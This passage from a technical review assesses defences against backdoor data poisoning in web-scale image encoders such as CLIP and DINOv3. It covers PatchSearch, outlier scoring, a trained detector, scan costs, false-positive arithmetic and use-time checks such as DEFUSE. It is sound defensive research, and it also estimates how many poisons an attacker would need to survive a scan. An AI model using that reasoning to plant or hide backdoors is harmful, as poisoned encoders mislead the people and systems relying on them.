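These figures are almost identical to those that Tejankar and colleagues report for PatchSearch. But when Qian and colleagues ran PatchSearch, using its published code with the same kind of network and poison rate, it found only 84.4% of the poisons. It deleted about 12,800 images, a tenth of the dataset, of which only 5.4% were poisons. The attack still succeeded 24.5% of the time for laptop and 15.1% for pirate ship. Qian and colleagues had to train their own poisoned encoders, which may explain part of the difference from the published results. PatchSearch is also sensitive to its settings. For one target, Tejankar and colleagues found that the share of poisons among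 the top 20 images ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the number of clusters, the number of images sampled from each and the share of clusters dropped per round. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contain poisons can't check which settings find them.

### Looking for images with distant neighbours

A cheaper method has worked well on captioned data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on suspect data and then looked for images whose features lie unusually far from those of other examples. They drew random batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs and compared each image with its 16 nearest neighbours in the batch. One of their scores is

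$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over its *k* nearest neighbours. A score well above 1 means that the image is more isolated than the examples around it.

Poisons in a CLIP model form a tight group far from clean images, so they would be close together if many were in the same batch. But at a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains only 0.2 poisons on average (calculated), so a poison's nearest neighbours in the batch are almost always clean and far away.

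Huang and colleagues scanned the 2.3 million pairs from CC3M that were still online. The scan took 15 minutes on four GPUs, not counting the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the model. With a patch trigger and a ResNet-50, a randomly chosen poison scored higher than a randomly chosen clean image 99.9% of the time.

The scan also found what appears to be an accidental backdoor. The highest-scoring images included pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles, and CC3M contained 798 of them with the same caption. The researchers used one of these pictures to compute a pattern that moved other images towards that caption. The pattern worked on 92% of ImageNet test images with their own model and 99% with a public model trained on the larger CC12M. Two patterns computed for an ordinary category, great white shark, worked on only 45% and 13%. This suggests that several hundred repetitive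 web images can create a strong shortcut in a model without any attacker, at least when they share a caption.

Without captions, the method has fewer points of comparison for each image, though the score can still be calculated. More importantly, captions help to isolate the poisons. An attacker can give pictures of unrelated things the same caption, and training then pulls those pictures away from similar clean ones. Poisons for unlabeled training usually show the target itself, and Li and colleagues found that triggered images then mix with clean images of the target. A poison would therefore have close, ordinary neighbours. If this inference is right, the method would work best on failed attacks, in which triggered images form a group separate from the target category.

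*DEFUSE*, a 2026 paper on checking images at the time of use, also states that this pattern of isolated poisons does not hold for backdoors in encoders trained on images alone. The closest test by Huang and colleagues put the trigger only on pictures whose captions already named the target. With ResNet-50, a poisoned image still scored higher than a clean one 97% of the time, but with a transformer this fell to about 70%, where 50% is chance. The attack succeeded only 19% of the time on the transformer, so the backdoor may have been too weak to detect, as with PatchSearch and MoCo v2.

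### A detector trained on known alterations

Gupta and Passerone propose running their ImageBind-based Poisoned Data Detector on curated web data before training a large model. The detector needs labelled examples of normal and altered images, but it doesn't need to be trained on the suspect data.

Of the 176,200 test images, 140,000 come from a single set of face pictures. The rest are 26,000 ImageNet pictures, 10,000 other faces and 200 images for testing two further types of alteration. Half of the images in each of the three large sets are altered, whereas 650 poisons in LVD-1689M would amount to one image in 2.6 million.

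The alterations also have little in common with backdoor poisons, because the pixel changes differ from picture to picture, while a backdoor needs a mark the attacker can reuse. The study didn't train an encoder on the altered images, so it doesn't show that they would plant a backdoor or do any other damage in training. Even among alterations of this kind, the detector did worse on one it had not seen in training. It is unclear whether it would flag a picture of a Rottweiler with a coloured square added, and it would also have to avoid flagging the many harmless stickers and logos in web images.

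The results are therefore weak evidence about web poisoning, but the design is still a useful example of a scan that a developer can run before training any model.

### What a scan would cost

Oquab and colleagues' curation of DINOv2's data offers a basis for estimating the compute needed to scan for poisons. Deduplication and retrieval took less than two days on 160 GPUs, or at most 7,680 GPU-hours, for a pool of about 1.2 billion images. At the same rate, one pass over DINOv3's pool of 17 billion images would take about 109,000 GPU-hours, and one over LVD-1689M, the dataset curated from that pool, would take about 10,800. Scanning after curation would therefore take about a tenth of the compute of scanning before it.

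The next table scales up the reported search compute in proportion to the number of images. The estimates exclude encoder training and are rough because the experiments used different GPUs and networks.

| Method | Needs an encoder trained on the suspect data | Reported search cost | Scaled to LVD-1689M | Needs a second training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | Yes | 6 GPU-hours for 127,000 images | 80,000 GPU-hours | Yes |
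| Cluster Activation Masking | Yes | – | Probably somewhat more than PatchSearch | Yes |
| Local outliers, Huang and colleagues | Yes, and tested only with captions | 1 GPU-hour for 2.3 million pairs | 730 GPU-hours | Yes |
| Poisoned Data Detector | No | – | About 10,800 GPU-hours, if one pass costs as much as DINOv2's curation | No |

For the first three methods, training takes the most time. On ImageNet-100, PatchSearch took 1.5 hours, compared with about 16 hours to train the encoder. Training a second encoder on the cleaned data would bring the total to about 33.5 hours, roughly twice as long as training without a defence.

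Developers could save time by stopping the first training run early. When Tejankar and colleagues tested a BYOL encoder with Rottweiler as the target, the trigger caused 3,145 false positives after 60 passes and 1,927 after 200, so the shorter run would have been enough. With ambulance as the target, though, the trigger caused only 285 false positives after 60 passes and 1,042 after 100. Developers could also search with a smaller network. But Carlini and Terzis found that their smallest network never learned the backdoor that larger ones did, so a small encoder could miss a backdoor that a 7-billion-parameter encoder would learn.

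PatchSearch would also need different settings at web scale. With 1,000 clusters, two images per cluster and a quarter of the clusters dropped each round, the search scores about 8,000 images in total (2 × 1,000 ÷ 0.25). That is 6% of ImageNet-100 but 0.0005% of LVD-1689M. An average cluster in LVD-1689M would contain 1.7 million images, of which the search would sample at most about 50. Even if all 650 poisons were in one cluster that lasted until the final round, the search would have about a 2% chance of sampling any of them.

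To keep clusters as small as in the laboratory, about 127 images each, a developer would need to create 13 million clusters and score 106 million images. Testing each patch on 1,000 other images would mean running the encoder about 106 billion times, equivalent to 63 passes over the dataset. The ratio is the same on ImageNet-100, where 63 passes take little compute. Using 316 test images per patch would reduce the work to about 20 passes, and this smaller number found poisons just as accurately in tests on two targets.

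A one-pass detector could add very little compute if it reused features from curation. Siméoni and colleagues, for instance, already computed DINOv2 features for 17 billion images to cluster them. But a trigger has little effect on the features of an encoder with no backdoor, so the detector needs some other way to recognise it. Detectors that use little compute therefore currently need examples of what to look for, and discovering an unknown trigger requires an encoder that has already learned it.

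### Why almost every flagged image would be clean

About half of the images that PatchSearch deleted in the laboratory were poisons, but one image in 200 was a poison to begin with. In general, the share of flagged images that are poisons is

$$\frac{rm}{rm + f(N-m)}$$

where *m* is the number of poisons among *N* images, *r* is the share of poisons that the detector flags, and *f* is the false-positive rate, here the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. As *N* grows and *m* stays fixed, clean images account for nearly everything the detector flags.

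The table's figures for LVD-1689M are all calculated, assuming that the dataset contains 650 poisons and that the detector catches them all. The first and third false-positive rates come from PatchSearch's results on ImageNet-100. PatchSearch deleted about 6,000 images when the dataset contained no poisons, and about 480 clean images when it searched with the poisoned BYOL encoder.

| False-positive rate | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisons |
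|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84 million | 0.0008% |
| 1% | 17 million | 0.004% |
| 0.4% | 6.4 million | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 169,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 2.6 million | 650 | 50% |

A small test can't show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1 in 2.6 million. Gupta and Passerone's best detector made no errors in its first test, which used 900 images, about half of them clean. With only about 450 clean images, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.67% at 95% confidence, which would mean 11 million false alarms in LVD-1689M. To show that the rate is below 1 in 2.6 million, the detector would have to process about 8 million clean images without a false alarm.

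Ranking the images by score and inspecting only the top ones would help if poisons had the very highest scores. Huang and colleagues found the birthday cakes this way. But even their figure of 99.9% (99.86% before rounding) means that, on average, 0.14% of clean images outrank a poison. That is about 3,200 images in their dataset, and would be 2.4 million in LVD-1689M.

At one image per second, a reviewer could check all 17 million flagged images in about 4,700 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work. But they would see only one poison in every 26,000 images and would probably miss many, and they couldn't see an invisible trigger at all.

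### Whether to discard everything flagged

A developer who only wants a safe training set can discard all 17 million flagged images without working out which are poisons. This would remove 1% of LVD-1689M, a small loss given that curation already dropped nine-tenths of the pool. The developer could probably replace the discarded images with ones that curation left out, after scanning those too.

Huang and colleagues' experiments support this approach. They deleted the 10% of CC3M with the highest outlier scores and retrained the model. With a patch trigger, only 0.01% of the data was poisoned, so at most one in 1,000 deleted images was a poison, but the attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Deleting 1% of the data was also enough to stop the patch-trigger attack. After the 10% deletion, accuracy at classifying images by category names fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. Across eight attacks,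 average linear-probe accuracy fell by about one point or less in seven and by about three points in the other.

Some of the deleted images were junk, such as placeholders for images that were no longer available, so losing them did no harm. A curated collection should contain less junk. In Qian and colleagues' re-run of PatchSearch, which also deleted about a tenth of the data, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 69.3% to 66.9%.

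The main danger is that false alarms will be concentrated in a few subjects. If the 20 highest-scoring patches show wheels instead of triggers, PatchSearch's classifier will learn to delete pictures with wheels. A detector that looks for isolated images will tend to flag unusual ones, which cluster balancing is meant to preserve. A subject that appears in 1 in 100,000 images has about 17,000 pictures in LVD-1689M, so losing all of them would barely change the overall deletion rate. These are inferences, but a developer could check them by comparing deletion rates across clusters before deleting anything.

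Discarding flagged images would therefore probably be acceptable if the losses were spread fairly evenly. It would also make the attack much harder. If a scan removed 98% of poisons, as in the best laboratory results, an attacker who needed 650 to survive would have to get about 32,500 into the training set (650 ÷ 0.02). But nobody appears to have shown that any detector finds 98% of poisons at web scale. A developer who wants to know whether an attack took place, or where the poisons came from, would still have to find 650 poisons among millions of clean images.

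### Defences that do not scan the training data

An alternative is to change training so that the encoder is less likely to learn the trigger. The simplest example is i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of one training picture into another. For MoCo v3 with ViT-B, Tejankar and colleagues found that i-CutMix reduced average false positives on triggered pictures from 1,709 to 242 and raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 71% to 76%. Combining it with PatchSearch reduced false positives to 19, fewer than for an ordinary encoder trained on clean data.

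The benefit comes from pasting in pieces of real pictures, since a black square or random noise didn't help. Tejankar and colleagues believe these pieces make the encoder use the whole image instead of relying on a small area. Pasting them in takes much less compute than a scan, but it has not been shown to work with DINOv3's combination of losses and crops.

Other defences work on the encoder after training. Retraining the whole network on clean, labelled data reduced false positives from 1,709 to 686 in the same setting, but left a substantial backdoor. Distillation on clean images removed more of the backdoor in experiments but requires a large trusted dataset. A developer can also search for a trigger by computing patterns that push many images towards one output, as Huang and colleagues did with the birthday cake. They already had a suspicious caption, whereas someone testing an encoder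 with no captions would have to choose among many possible targets.

The last option is to check pictures at use. *DEFUSE* does this by regenerating each picture from its features:

1. Take an image generator that has already learned from other data, and adapt it to produce pictures from the suspect encoder's features. This requires a set of public images but no labels or known poisons.
2. When a new picture arrives, compute its features with the suspect encoder and generate a picture from them.
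3. Compare the two pictures using a trusted encoder such as DINOv2, and flag the original if they show different things.

*DEFUSE* generates a picture from the encoder's features for each input and compares it with the input. If a photo of a bicycle contains the attacker's trigger and the encoder gives it the features of a Rottweiler, the generator should produce a Rottweiler or something meaningless, and the mismatch reveals the attack. The comparison has to be between the contents of the two pictures, because the features omit most of the detail needed to reproduce the input exactly. *DEFUSE* reports better detection than earlier methods for encoders trained with and without captions, but generating a picture for every input would be slow and expensive for a large service.

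*The Platonic Defense* skips the generator and compares features directly. It relies on evidence that large encoders trained separately come to represent the same images as similar. A small network learns to predict whether features from the suspect encoder and features from one or more trusted encoders belong to the same picture. It trains on matched and mismatched pairs, so it needs no examples of poisons. When a picture of a bicycle contains the trigger, the suspect encoder produces dog features and the trusted encoders produce bicycle features, so the network should classify them as mismatched. A second version replaces the suspect encoder's features with an estimate of what they should have been.

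The paper proves that, for an ideal version of its score, the average gap between matched and mismatched pairs is at least as large as the information that the encoders' features share. The proof covers pairs from different pictures, but a trigger might move a picture's features only part of the way to the target. The gap could then be smaller, though this is an inference.

Both methods also produce false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that handles a million pictures a day would wrongly flag 10,000, and discarding a user's picture is more disruptive than discarding a training image. Both methods use a single set of features for the whole picture, so they may miss changes in the separate patch features that DINOv3 provides for segmentation. Neither method identifies the poisons in the training data, so another encoder trained on the same data could learn the same backdoor.

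Their reliance on trusted encoders such as DINOv2 is a particular problem for web poisoning, because those encoders also learned from web images. Using encoders trained on different collections offers some protection. DINOv2's images came from web pages and most of DINOv3's came from Instagram, so an attacker who poisoned only one of these sources would probably cause a disagreement that the check could detect. But an attacker who got the same kind of poison into both could give both encoders the same backdoor, and they would then agree on the wrong label.
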